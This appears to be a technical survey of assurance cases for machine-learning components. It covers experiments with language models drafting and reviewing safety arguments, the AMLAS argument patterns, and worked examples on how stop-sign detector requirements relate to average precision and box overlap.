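Many companies don't have machine-readable models of their systems, but they have reports, spreadsheets and test records that language models can read. An early experiment, *GPT-4 and Safety Case Generation* (2023), had GPT-4 generate 32 safety cases without starting from argument patterns and compared them with two written by people. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (Odu, Belle and colleagues, 2024; journal version 2025) gave language models a pattern to fill in.

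The researchers collected six patterns and five assurance cases that experts had built from them. The cases covered a collision-avoidance system for drones, an underwater robot, a pump that lets hospital patients control their pain relief, an instant-messaging server, and a system for diagnosing eye disease. The eye-disease case served as a worked example in some prompts. They rewrote each pattern as a list of statements, such as "SupportedBy (G0, S0, 1)", and asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to produce the finished argument. They ran every setup five times and compared the results with the experts' versions.

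Without a pattern or any other help, the models did very badly. The best median score for matching text was 0.05 out of 1. The set-up that did best overall included the pattern, the worked example and information about the system. Odu and colleagues also ran a version that left out the system information and was otherwise the same. These are GPT-4o's median scores:

| System | Text match, with system information | Text match, without | Similarity of meaning, with | Similarity of meaning, without |
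|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone collision avoidance | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Underwater robot | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| Pain-relief pump | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Messaging server | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

GPT-4o scored 0.83 for the drone system when given only the system's name and the pattern. Most of the text in that argument is boilerplate, so a model can score well by copying the pattern. For three of the four systems, the text matched the expert's argument more closely when the researchers withheld information about the system. Similarity of meaning is a more useful measure here, and for the pump it rose from 0.37 to 0.73 when GPT-4o had that information. Neither score measures whether an entry is true, and similarity to an expert's argument is a weak test of an argument's quality.

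Two of the researchers therefore also rated 40 generated arguments by hand, on a scale from 1 (totally reasonable) to 5 (unreasonable). GPT-4o's arguments averaged 2.75 and GPT-4 Turbo's 3.05, both close to "moderately reasonable". The drone arguments scored best, and those for the pump were among the worst.

The most instructive errors involved repeated claims. The expert's argument for the underwater robot, which combined the ALARP pattern with another one, had 24 elements. In one set-up GPT-4o produced 42 and GPT-4 Turbo only 18. The pattern allowed "one or more" copies of a claim, and the expert had made three. GPT-4 Turbo made one. GPT-4o made three but also added support for two that the expert had deliberately left undeveloped. One copy and three copies both fit the pattern, so a check of form would accept either. The correct number depends on information about the robot, which Denney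 and Pai's method takes from the table and the model-based method takes from the design. Here the language model had to work it out from a description.

GPT-4o's invented support is probably a more dangerous mistake than a missing claim, because it can make an open question look answered, while a missing claim leaves the argument visibly incomplete. The models also sometimes repeated a goal with the same label or left pattern symbols in the finished argument.

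The published cases all predated the models' training cut-off, so the models may have seen some of the answers. Odu and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by putting the patterns into a new format. They concluded that language models could write first drafts for experts to correct. Yu and colleagues report that Odu's group later turned the method into an online tool called SmartGSN and used it for a car's software.

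Ikhwantri and Marijan (2026), in *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis*, examined the links between boxes in the same GPT-4o arguments. They matched each generated box to the most similar one in the expert's argument, and found a match for about 75% of the experts' boxes. Only about half of the links between matched boxes agreed. This suggests that GPT-4o was better at writing claims than at working out which ones support which. However, the published data contained only the text of the boxes, so the researchers had GPT-4o work out the links afterwards. Some of the wrong links may come from this step.

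*An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent system that searches for the evidence itself, and applies it to a wildfire monitoring product that has to comply with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The system starts from a legal requirement rather than an argument pattern. A language model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, repeatedly searches the company's documents until it rates what it has found as sufficient, and then writes an argument. The system produced 70 assurance cases with 356 items of evidence, of which 307 (86%) cited a document. The other 49 can help the company find where it may lack documentation.

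A citation makes it possible to check an entry, but nobody has checked it yet. Report 14 would count towards the 86%, which the researchers say measures traceability and not whether the evidence is correct. They also trained a small model to judge whether one statement supports another, and it was right on 88% of 24 test pairs taken from an independent auditor's records. But the product's owner, who is also a co-author, reviewed a sample of the model's judgements and agreed with only 42% of them. With so few examples, it is hard to know which number to believe.

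### Reviewing arguments with language models

Language models could also review assurance cases, not just draft them. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash each review four cases written by people. The models checked whether the evidence related to the claims, whether the structure was sound and whether the wording was clear. They also looked for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them. With three kinds of prompt and five runs of each, the study produced 960 reviews.

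One of the co-authors rated every review from 1 (best) to 5 for how informative, coherent and useful it was. DeepSeek-R1 did best, averaging 1.95 when its prompt included step-by-step instructions and an example review. With the same kind of prompt, GPT-4.1 averaged 2.19, GPT-4o 2.49 and Gemini 2.53. Reviews generated without step-by-step instructions were much vaguer. Usefulness was generally the weakest of the three ratings, partly because the reviews repeatedly criticised the lack of supporting documents, which the models had not received.

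Some of the comments were good. In the safety case for a self-driving car's software, one claim about design and another about operation relied on the same test logs, and DeepSeek-R1 flagged that the logs might not cover both. A program that checks only form would not find this problem, because the notation allows two claims to share evidence.

The models also made mistakes that a simple program would not. All four missed some undeveloped claims, which a program can find by listing every goal with no support beneath it. In the pump's safety case, two different claims had the label G3, one about giving too much of the drug and one about giving too little. Gemini reported that both lacked support, when only the first did. It makes more sense to check the structure with ordinary software and use language models for questions about meaning.

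The experiment couldn't measure how many real flaws the models missed, because there was no agreed list of flaws to compare with. The models' scores for the assurance cases don't help much either. The models mostly rated the cases as mediocre, but agreed with one another about as often as they would have by chance. Yu and colleagues concluded that people still need to refine the reviews. They also cite a critical survey by Graydon and Lehman (2025), who found that more research is needed to establish whether language models can do this kind of work.

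All of these experiments used models much weaker than the best ones available in late 2026, which would probably make fewer mistakes with labels and links. Better models will still need information about the system. The number of hazards on an underwater robot depends on the robot, so a model can't work it out from only the pattern and the robot's name.

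## Argument patterns for a machine-learned component

Researchers at the University of York developed an argument pattern for machine-learned components through their work on a deep-learning system that diagnoses retinal disease and refers patients for treatment. In *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis using Deep Learning*, Picardi and Habli wanted a reusable structure that would make the clinical context clear as well as report that a model had matched a performance figure. The York group published a pattern in 2019, and Picardi, Paterson and colleagues refined it in 2020 in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*.

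### What the top claim covers

The top claim in the refined pattern is that the model satisfies its ML safety requirements in the defined operating context. An ML safety requirement is something the component must do for the system to be safe, restated in terms that apply to a trained model, such as a minimum detection rate in a given range of lighting. The evidence must show that the model meets those particular requirements, so good performance figures alone are not enough.

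Accuracy is a poor measure of safety because it counts all mistakes equally. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) note that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph matters less than misreading it as 70 mph. Suppose one model misreads 20 of 1,000 such signs as 30 mph, while another misreads only 10, but as 70 mph. The second model is more accurate (99% against 98%) but much more dangerous. The guidance also includes results from a retinal system that sorts patients into four levels of urgency. The model classed urgent cases as routine 13 times, and one human specialist did so 20 times. That count is more relevant to safety than overall accuracy, which gives the same weight to making an urgent patient wait and seeing a routine patient early.

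A model can meet all its requirements and still be part of an unsafe system. In the wider safety case, four claims together support the system-level claim that the team acceptably manages the component's contribution to safety. One is the claim about the model. The others are that the team has integrated the component safely, monitors it in operation, and controls updates. For example, a stop-sign detector could pass every test on a workstation and then contribute to a crash because a slow connection delivers its output half a second late. This failure falls under the integration claim, and evidence about the model would not reveal it.

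### Confidence arguments

The 2020 diagram for the model contains a single claim, supported by one item of evidence, the verification results. Five contexts specify what the claim means: the operating environment, the ML safety requirements, the trained model, the development data and the test data. The diagram also has six assurance claim points, drawn as small black squares, one for the evidence and one for each context. Each point marks where the team must provide a confidence argument, which gives reasons to trust something the main argument relies on.

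Suppose the main argument states that a detector found 96% of the signs in its test set. If the people who labelled the images overlooked most of the half-hidden signs, the statement is still true, but it is much weaker evidence than it appears. The team would explain who labelled the images and how it checked their work in the confidence argument for the test data. Keeping this explanation separate leaves the main argument short enough to follow.

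Five of the six assurance claim points concern contexts, which neither confidence pattern in Luo, Li and van den Brand's survey covered. This emphasis makes sense for a learned component, since the data and the model are both contexts in the diagram and most of what can go wrong is in one or the other.

Picardi and colleagues provide one pattern for all these confidence arguments. Its top claim is "{Activities} ensure {Desiderata} for {Artefact}". An artefact is something the project produces, such as a data set, and a desideratum is a property that the artefact ought to have. The team makes one claim for each desideratum, and supports it with claims about what it did to achieve that property and evidence that it worked. The desiderata come from an earlier survey by Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson:

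| Artefact | Desideratum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Relevant | Matches the system and the environment where it will operate |
| | Complete | Covers the conditions that the model has to cope with |
| | Balanced | Has enough examples of each class |
| | Accurate | Has correct labels and measurements |
| Model | Performant | Reaches the required scores |
| | Robust | Still works when inputs differ somewhat from the training data |
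| | Interpretable | Lets people understand its outputs well enough for the purpose |
| Verification | Comprehensive | Covers the requirements and the range of inputs |
| | Contextually relevant | Relates to conditions that the system could really meet |
| | Comprehensible | Makes sense to safety experts who are not machine-learning specialists |

Models should ideally be reusable too, but this has less to do with safety. The team must also show that verification was independent of development. The confidence argument has to show that the ML safety requirements preserve the intent of the original safety requirements, leave nothing out and are unambiguous.

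The word "ensure" is too strong for much of the evidence that teams are likely to have. One of the paper's examples requires that small scratches on a camera lens not greatly affect a classifier. The ML requirement is an accuracy of at least 0.98 with a scratch of up to 1 mm. As evidence, the developers added synthetic scratches to the training images and took test images through a real lens that they had scratched in a laboratory. Adding synthetic scratches makes robustness more likely but does not ensure it. The images taken through the real lens are much better evidence, as long as the model scores at least 0.98 on them.

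The confidence pattern also has two assurance claim points of its own, so a confidence argument may itself need one. Picardi and colleagues give no rule for where to stop.

### How the six AMLAS patterns connect

The York group then expanded the single claim into a method called Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS). It has six stages, each with its own argument pattern and a list of activities that produce the evidence. It is mainly for supervised learning that takes place before deployment, and Paterson and colleagues note that they are not primarily concerned with generative models such as large language models. Their 2025 journal version has these six patterns, with the wording of the claims slightly simplified here:

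| Pattern | Top claim | Evidence named in the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The component satisfies its safety requirements in the defined environment | None of its own |
| Requirements | The model, as developed, satisfies the component's safety requirements | Results of validating the ML safety requirements |
| Data | The data used to develop and verify the model is sufficient | Report justifying the data requirements; validation results for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
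| Learning | The development of the model is sufficient | Internal test results; model development log |
| Verification | The model satisfies {ML safety requirement} | Justification of the verification data; test results; formal verification results |
| Deployment | The component, as deployed in the system, satisfies its safety requirements | Deployment validation report; integration test plan and results |

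The scoping pattern is at the top, and the requirements and deployment patterns continue the argument below it. The requirements pattern leads to a separate copy of the verification pattern for each ML safety requirement. A detector with two performance requirements and three robustness requirements would need five copies. The data and learning patterns join the requirements pattern at assurance claim points, which makes them confidence arguments. They give reasons to trust the data and the model, but do not directly support the claim that the model meets a requirement.

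AMLAS shows fewer assurance claim points than the 2020 pattern. The claims that the requirements are right and that the tests are good enough are now part of the main argument, which makes them harder to overlook. But Paterson and colleagues left out confidence arguments for the descriptions of the system and its environment to keep the scoping diagram clear. They say that such arguments may be appropriate, but a team that works only from the diagram could easily miss this.

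### Scoping and requirements

The scoping pattern divides the argument into the development of the component and its deployment. It includes an assumption that the system safety process has correctly identified the component's safety requirements. According to Hawkins and colleagues, the safety case for the whole system should support this assumption with a full argument and evidence. Different people may write the safety cases for the component and the system, so each group might believe that the other has justified the assumption. The description of the environment can also easily be weak, because nobody can completely describe a public road.

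In the requirements pattern, the team has to show that the ML safety requirements are a valid development of the component's safety requirements, and that the model satisfies them. The pattern divides the second claim into performance and robustness requirements, and the team can add other kinds, such as interpretability, where they affect safety.

The claim about validity is probably the most likely to get too little support, because it doesn't involve the model and good test results can't make up for a bad requirement. In an example from the AMLAS guidance, a car must identify pedestrians "in their correct position". This becomes the ML requirement that each box the model draws must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. Someone still has to show that a box 10% too large is accurate enough for the car to tell whether the person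 is on the pavement or in the road.

AMLAS suggests two ways to get this evidence. Domain experts can review the requirements, or engineers can simulate a system that meets them, which doesn't require training a model. In the pedestrian example, engineers could simulate a car whose detector always draws boxes exactly 10% too large. If the simulated car hits people, the requirement is too loose.

Some safety requirements don't carry over fully to the model. For instance, a time limit on detection depends partly on the hardware, so testing the model alone can't show that the limit is met. The pattern includes a justification where the team should explain any such gaps, which the system safety process must then address.

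### Data and learning

The top claim of the data pattern applies to three data sets. The developers train and tune the model on development data and compare candidate models on internal test data. Verification data is for the final, independent check. The claim divides into two: that the data requirements are sufficient to make it possible to develop a model that satisfies the ML safety requirements, and that the data meets those data requirements. (In the 2025 diagram these claims are labelled G2.2 and G2.3, which are also the labels of two claims in the requirements pattern. The 2021 guidance has them as G3.2 and G3.3, and a team should use those.)

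The claim is only that such a model is "possible" because, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, data alone can't guarantee that a model will meet its requirements. The claim is also hard to support before a model has been trained and verified. The evidence is a report that may draw on expert review and statistical analysis, but a weak report can easily be just an opinion that the data looks adequate. The most convincing support comes later, when a model trained on the data passes verification.

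Completeness is hard to achieve because the data has to cover so many combinations of conditions. One example in the guidance is a classifier for 43 kinds of road sign, with seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of occlusion (how much of the sign is hidden). That gives 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. A systematic check might, for example, find no images of a half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning. For most practical systems the team can't fill every gap, so it has to list the gaps and argue that they don't matter.

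Accurate labels can also be difficult to obtain. The guidance cites a study in which three retinal specialists labelled images by majority vote, then labelled them again by discussing the cases until they agreed. The same model made 30% fewer errors with the labels from the discussions.

The pattern is also inconsistent in applying the balance and completeness claims to all three data sets, since Paterson and colleagues say elsewhere that verification data need not be balanced or complete. It should contain a disproportionate number of difficult cases, such as an obscured sign in fog and low light. A team should therefore write separate requirements for the verification data, because its best test set may otherwise fail the balance and completeness claims.

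The learning pattern contains a claim that the selected model satisfies the ML safety requirements on the internal test data, and a claim that the approach to developing it was sufficient. The second claim is divided into claims that the type of model, its parameters and the development process were all appropriate. All three rest on one document, the model development log, in which the developers record their decisions and reasons. This is the weak part of the pattern, because a log written by the developers can show that they had a reason for each choice, but not that the reasons were good.

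The internal test results are weaker evidence than they seem, because the developers use them to choose between models. Suppose a detector must find 95% of signs, and the developers train 20 candidates that would each find 94% on the road. On a test set of 400 signs, chance moves each score up or down by about 1.2 percentage points. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best of the 20 will typically score about 96%. The developers would select it and report that it passes, even though it is no better than the others and doesn't meet the requirement. A fresh test set would probably show that it falls short.

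### Verification and deployment

The verification pattern applies to one ML safety requirement at a time. The team must argue that verification was independent of development, and support the requirement by testing, formal verification or both. If it tests, it must show that the model passes, that the test platform is representative of the platform the model will run on, and that the test data is sufficient to verify what the requirement was intended to achieve. If it uses formal verification, it must show that the proof holds and that the mathematical model in the proof represents the real model and its environment well enough.

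Independence between development and verification matters because developers who see the verification data can fix individual failures without fixing the general problem. If they learn that the model missed a sign behind a particular tree, they can train it on that image, but it may still miss signs behind other trees. Hawkins and colleagues therefore require the team to hide the verification data from the developers. They would also like independence to increase with how critical the model is, up to having separate organisations develop and verify it.

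The claim that the test data is sufficient is the hardest to support. The claims that the test platform and the formal model are representative are easy to neglect because the AMLAS guidance explicitly leaves them undeveloped. Even a valid proof can be nearly irrelevant. As the guidance points out, a proof that the classification of one image stays the same if every pixel value changes by less than 0.06 is little evidence of whether the network can recognise the image in rain.

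The deployment pattern returns to the component's original safety requirements. The team argues that any differences between the actual hardware and software and those assumed during development are harmless, that integration testing shows the deployment is sufficient, and that the team has a process for handling violated assumptions throughout the component's life. The claim about integration testing divides into claims that the tests are sufficient and that the component passed them. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a car whose small onboard computer needs a lightweight version of the software library used for training. This version stores the model's weights at lower precision, so the team has to repeat the verification tests on the car's hardware.

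The claim about the rest of the component's life is the weakest in this pattern. The diagram gives it a log of deployment assumptions as context, but no supporting evidence. The 2021 version was more demanding, with separate claims that the design includes sufficient monitoring for erroneous behaviour and that the system's response to such behaviour is acceptable. For example, a car that relies on a daylight-only detector could measure the light level and hand control back to the driver at dusk. A team using the 2025 pattern could put these older claims under the new one, which might otherwise be supported only by a written procedure.

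### Other ways to structure the argument

In *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019) use a pattern much like the one from Picardi and colleagues, also with six assurance claim points. Their main addition is a precise account of what a test result contributes. They treat the specification as a contract: when an input i satisfies certain assumptions A(i), the model's output M(i) should satisfy a guarantee G(i, M(i)). The safety case needs this to happen with a probability above some target c. Testers can't try every input, so they take a sample s and check whether its score E(s) is above a threshold m. In slightly simplified notation, the test supports the claim only if:

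E(s) > m ⇒ P(G(i, M(i)) | A(i)) > c

The confidence arguments have to justify the inference from the evidence to the claim. Burton and colleagues divide this justification into four claims: the sample can reveal the relevant faults, it is representative, the score correlates with the probability that matters, and the results extend to the whole range of inputs, even when some causes of failure are unknown.

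A detector can meet its target on the test set but miss it in use if the mix of cases is different. For example, a detector might find 99% of partly hidden pedestrians whose legs are visible, but only 70% of those whose legs are hidden. If a tenth of the partly hidden pedestrians in the test set have hidden legs, the detector scores 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 70 = 96.1%, above a target of 95%. On a street lined with parked cars, where half of them have hidden legs, it would find only 84.5%.

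Burton and colleagues found signs of this kind of dependence in a network they trained on CityPersons, a set of street photographs. They looked for internal channels that responded to the lower half of the body. The ten channels they list were active for 80% to 85% of detected pedestrians in normal images, but for at most 25% when the researchers masked the lower half. They did not report how many more pedestrians the network missed as a result. Still, the experiment suggests that a test set needs examples with different parts of the body hidden. A requirement for "occluded pedestrians" would not make this clear.

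The safety consultancy Adelard took a broader approach. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for Britain's defence research laboratory, Dstl, in a notation called Claims, Arguments and Evidence, where a "side claim" explains why the lower claims are enough to support the one above. GSN can express the same thing with a justification, but a side claim is itself a claim and can have evidence beneath it. The templates also include defeaters, or reasons for doubt. They are meant to support a team's own thinking rather than to be filled in like forms.

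Adelard's template for a learned sensor has one branch on how the team developed it and another on real and simulated trials. The development branch covers the algorithm, the tools, the data and the training process, so it overlaps heavily with the AMLAS data and learning patterns. The template differs from AMLAS in using the development evidence to set an initial degree of belief in the sensor, which the trial results then update. A side claim has to justify the calculation, and Bloomfield and colleagues call it "extremely important and technically challenging". One difficulty is that the measures from simulations, benchmarks and road trials are hard to compare, let alone combine.

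Putting numbers on claims can show how weak the evidence is. In one of the report's examples, which it describes as rather speculative, human drivers had to take over from a test fleet 110 times in 1.4 million miles. This record would support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the fleet would have no more than 89 crashes per million miles, compared with about 2 for ordinary cars in the United States. The figure of 89 presumably counts every takeover as a possible crash, which makes it very pessimistic, but a qualitative claim that the trials "went well" would have hidden the gap.

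In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) make the most quantitative argument. Their claims are about the probability that a classifier gets a randomly chosen input wrong. To estimate it, they divide the possible inputs into small regions and work out how often inputs from each region will occur in use (the operational profile). They then estimate how often the model is wrong in each region and combine the results. The safety argument is mainly about whether the team carried out these steps rigorously.

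In a much simplified example with three regions, a classifier spends 80% of its time in clear weather with an error rate of 0.1%, 15% in rain with 1%, and 5% in fog with 8%. The overall error rate is 0.08% + 0.15% + 0.4% = 0.63%. If the split turns out to be 10% fog and 75% clear weather, the rate rises to about 1.0%, although the model hasn't changed. A single overall figure also counts harmless and dangerous errors together, unless the team restricts it to failures that affect safety.

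Teams can use a narrower pattern, developed for cars, to argue that a learned component correctly implements the safety requirements given to it. The pattern is part of a method for producing the safety case for a whole vehicle. Its developers demonstrated the pattern on a pedestrian-avoidance system. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, does not cover machine learning.

Paterson and colleagues criticise the work by Burton, Adelard and Dong for not explaining how to link the proposed structures to model development activities. AMLAS does have the clearest instructions, with a numbered list of activities and documents for each stage. The criticism is a little harsh on Adelard, whose report discusses sources of evidence at length and suggests a remedy for each defeater.

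All these structures can use evidence about the finished model, and AMLAS and Adelard's template also rely heavily on evidence about how the team made it. They differ more in how they combine the two kinds of evidence. In AMLAS, the requirements contain numbers, such as a detection rate of 95%, but the team judges how confident to be in each claim. Adelard and Dong try to calculate at least part of that confidence. The calculation is more informative if its inputs are sound, but estimates of how often a car will meet fog, or how much confidence a good training process justifies, can be very uncertain. AMLAS is probably the more practical starting point for most teams, who can use Burton's four claims to check the test data.

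### Does a good process show that the model is good?

A team can train its labellers, keep a thorough log and follow every recommended step, and still produce a bad model. Training involves chance, so the same process can produce models that behave differently. A safety case consisting mostly of records of good practice could therefore fairly be criticised for describing the team rather than the product.

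The verification pattern answers much of this objection. Hawkins and colleagues require at least one verification activity for every ML safety requirement, and its result has to concern the model itself. If the detector finds 91% of signs and the requirement is 95%, the claim fails regardless of what the development log contains. The data and learning patterns join the argument at assurance claim points, so they can strengthen or weaken trust in a test result but can't replace one.

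The value of test results as evidence depends in turn on process. A result such as "the model found 96% of these signs" describes one model's performance on one set of images. Whether it is evidence of performance on the road depends on how people collected the images, who labelled them, and whether the developers had already seen them. The claims about independence and sufficient test data cover these questions, and most of the evidence for those claims will be about process.

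For rare failures, testing alone may also be impractical. If a system passes n independent and representative trials without a failure, the team can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing a rate below one in a million this way would take about three million trials without a failure. A team with less data needs some other reason for confidence, such as a proof or a good development process. Adelard's initial degree of belief is meant to account for such reasons, although there is no agreed way to derive a probability from a well-kept development log.

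The verification pattern also covers only the listed ML safety requirements. If nobody has turned a hazard into one of these requirements, the safety case has no copy of the pattern for that hazard, so nobody tests for it.

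## Deriving checkable requirements from the claims in a pattern

Argument patterns can also help a team write its requirements, because somebody has to fill each blank in a claim with something specific. The context attached to the claim gives the conditions under which it must hold, and the supporting evidence determines how someone will check it. In the AMLAS verification pattern, for example, a team can't sensibly replace {ML safety requirement} with "sees stop signs well", because no test result would settle whether that was true.

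Picardi and colleagues give an example from medical imaging, in which a component must identify conditions from scans taken in UK hospitals. One claim is that the training data is complete, and the team has to use the context to specify what "complete" means. The hospitals use four models of MRI scanner, so the data must include scans from all four. The evidence is that the training set includes them, which anyone with access to the records can confirm.

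Another requirement in the same table is that the data contain "sufficient samples" of people pushing bicycles. Two assessors could look at the same 200 images and disagree about whether they were enough. A checkable requirement has a measure, a threshold, a set of conditions and a test method, so that both assessors would reach the same verdict. The scanner requirement almost qualifies, but a single scan from the fourth machine would meet it.

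The numerical thresholds in a requirement have to come from the hazard analysis, because the patterns don't supply them. AMLAS, for example, gives no basis for requiring a detector to find signs in 95% of frames rather than 99%. The team then has to show that each threshold keeps its meaning when restated in machine learning terms.

### Satisfying a requirement and validating it

A model satisfies a requirement if it does what the requirement states. Validating the requirement means showing that it preserves the intent of the higher-level requirement above it. The AMLAS requirements pattern has separate claims for satisfaction (G2.2) and validity (G2.3).

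*The Principles of Software Safety Assurance* (Hawkins, Habli and Kelly) illustrates the difference with the crash of Lufthansa Flight 2904 in Warsaw on 14 September 1993. The aircraft had spoilers and thrust reversers to slow it after landing. Deploying them in the air could be catastrophic, so the safety requirement was to deploy them only on the ground. The designers had to express "on the ground" in terms of sensor readings. In simplified form, the spoilers needed either more than 12 tons of weight on each main landing gear or wheels turning faster than 72 knots, while the thrust reversers needed the weight on both gears. That day the aircraft touched down banked to the right on a very wet runway. Only one landing gear carried weight, and its wheel slid over the water without turning fast enough. The software did what its detailed requirements stated, the pilots could not override it,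 and two of the 70 people on board died.

The detailed requirements did prevent deployment in the air, but they did not preserve the other half of the intent, that the aircraft should be able to brake once it had landed. They also assumed that a landed aircraft has weight on both sides or spinning wheels. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) analyses an automated braking system in similar terms, treating failures as mismatches between what people expect, what they assume about the environment and what the system does.

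In control engineering, a perception contract makes the two tasks mathematically precise. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a perception module whose output depends on the system's state x and on the environment. The contract M gives a set of permitted outputs M(x) for each state. It must meet two conditions. The real module's outputs must fall within M(x), at least in some stated part of the environment, and the whole system must remain safe whichever output in M(x) the controller receives. For a car that steers by camera, M(x) might contain every estimate within 20 cm of the car's true position in the lane. For satisfaction, testers would check whether the camera is that accurate. For validation, control engineers would prove that an error of up to 20 cm never takes the car out of its lane. Doing this for a whole car in traffic is much harder, but the second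 condition is a good model of what a validity argument should establish.

### The stop-sign requirements

The AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues has teams write the component's safety requirements without mentioning machine learning or its metrics, and translate them afterwards. Paterson and colleagues follow this order in their stop-sign example, which has three levels:

| Level | Label | Requirement, slightly shortened |
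|---|---|---|
| Component | SR1 | Detect any stop sign on the planned path, in its correct location, in 95% of frames where one is within 80 metres |
| | SR2 | Less than a 1% probability, in each frame, of reporting a stop sign on the planned route where none exists |
| | SR3 | Detect stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position |
| Model | MLR1 | Mean average precision of at least 0.90 in detecting a stop sign |
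| | MLR2 | Meet MLR1 over a listed range of weather, lighting and sign conditions |
| Data | DR1 to DR5 | Representative images, UK signs only, complete label boxes, equal numbers of each sign, every viable combination of conditions |

SR3 is included because a sign's position determines which vehicles it applies to. For instance, a stop sign on a motorway exit does not apply to cars staying on the motorway.

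The component requirements are fairly clear, but they depend on the rest of the car. At ten frames a second, a detector with a false-report rate just under 1% would report a non-existent stop sign about once every ten seconds. That is tolerable only if the component that decides when to brake ignores isolated reports. A validity argument for SR2 therefore has to include the design of that component.

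### Average precision and the 95% requirement

Paterson and colleagues replace the three component requirements with a single score, mean average precision, because it incorporates recall, precision and the accuracy of the boxes. They add that the threshold must be justified by showing that a model that reaches it also meets SR1, SR2 and SR3.

A model can reach the threshold without meeting SR1. Suppose a detector is run on 1,000 frames with one stop sign in each. It finds 900 of the signs, never finds the other 100 and makes no false detections. The precision at each correct detection is 1.00, so the average precision is 900 × 1.00 / 1,000 = 0.90. The detector meets MLR1, but it finds signs in only 90% of frames, and SR1 requires 95%.

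Precision can't be higher than 1, so average precision can't be higher than the largest share of signs the detector ever finds. A score of 0.90 therefore guarantees only that the detector can find at least 90% of them. Raising the required score to 0.95 would guarantee finding 95% of the signs only if the car accepted every detection, however low its confidence, including all the false ones.

MLR1 does not guarantee SR2 either. Suppose a second detector finds all 1,000 signs with confidence above 0.8, but also reports signs in 500 of 10,000 empty frames, with confidence between 0.5 and 0.8. Every correct detection ranks above every false one, so the average precision is 1.00. If the car's cut-off is 0.5, the detector reports a non-existent sign in 5% of empty frames, five times the limit.

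A detector can also meet both requirements and be rejected for its average precision. Suppose a test has 1,000 sign frames and 100,000 empty ones, which is closer to ordinary driving. A third detector finds 950 of the signs and makes a false report in 900 of the empty frames, or 0.9%. If the true and false reports are evenly mixed in confidence, precision is about 950 / 1,850, or 0.51, and average precision is about 0.49. Average precision depends heavily on how many empty frames the testers include, whereas SR2 is a rate per frame.

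MLR1 isn't fully checkable, because it leaves out some of the details needed to calculate the score. It does not give the minimum overlap for a correct detection. If a detector finds every 40-pixel sign but always draws the box 8 pixels to one side, the intersection over union (IoU) is 32 / 48, or 0.67. With a minimum of 0.5, the average precision is 1.00. A common alternative takes the mean over ten minimums from 0.50 to 0.95, and the same detector then scores 0.40. One assessor would pass it and the other would fail it. The word "mean" is also a trap, since it normally refers to a mean over classes. If a detector recognised nine other kinds of sign perfectly and never found a stop sign, its mean average precision over the ten classes would be 0.90. (MLR1 does specify stop signs, which should rule out this reading.)

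Computer-vision researchers have criticized average precision for reasons unrelated to safety cases. *One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) shows three sets of detections for the same image that have identical average precision but very different faults. It proposes an error score that splits into three parts, for missed objects, false detections and poorly placed boxes. Those parts correspond roughly to SR1, SR2 and SR3, so reporting them separately would be more useful here than any combined figure.

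Paterson and colleagues warn that a single threshold is rarely enough to define safe performance. To choose between trained models, they suggest plotting false negatives against false positives, which means measuring SR1 and SR2 separately. MLR1 seems to be a simplification for a worked example, but a team that copied it into a real safety case would have a serious gap in its argument.

### Overlap and distance

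MLR1 uses the overlap between boxes in an image, as a fraction of their area, while SR3 uses a distance in metres on the road. To connect the two, Paterson and colleagues propose calculating distances from the video images and showing that an overlap too small to meet MLR1 also violates SR3.

This is the wrong way round. The team will know that the model meets MLR1 and will want to conclude that it meets SR3, so the team needs to show that good enough overlap guarantees a small enough distance or, equivalently, that every violation of SR3 would also violate MLR1. Showing that poor overlap means too large a distance does not rule out good overlap with too large a distance.

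The proposed link doesn't hold in general either. If the detector places a 75 cm wide stop sign one metre too far to the left but at the correct distance, the box doesn't overlap the sign, yet the position error is within 1.2 metres.

The link holds in the direction the team needs for sideways errors, since an IoU of at least 0.5 means the centre of the box can be off by at most half the sign's width, or about 38 cm. Errors in distance from the car can be much larger. Suppose the car estimates distance from the size of the box, and the sign is 80 metres away. A box with the right centre and shape but half the area has an IoU of 0.5. It is 71% as wide as it should be, so the sign appears to be 113 metres away, an error of 33 metres. Staying within 1.2 metres would require the width to be right to about 1.5%, or about a third of a pixel for a sign 20 pixels wide. No realistic overlap threshold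 could guarantee that. The car would have to get the distance from another sensor or a map, and the team would have to test the final position directly.

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, prove a result that does run in the right direction, for a different safety property. They want a predicted box to cover the whole object, so that a car doesn't treat the uncovered part as empty road. If the IoU is at least α, enlarging the predicted box about its centre by a factor of

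k = (2 − α) / α

always covers the true box. The proof finds the worst case. An IoU of at least α means that the overlapping region has at least a fraction α of the true box's area. The true box can therefore be at most 1/α times as wide as that region, and this happens when the two have the same height. The enlargement has to be greatest when they also line up at one edge, because all the missing width is then on the other side. If the overlapping region has width x, its half-width of x/2 must grow by x(1/α − 1), which gives the formula.

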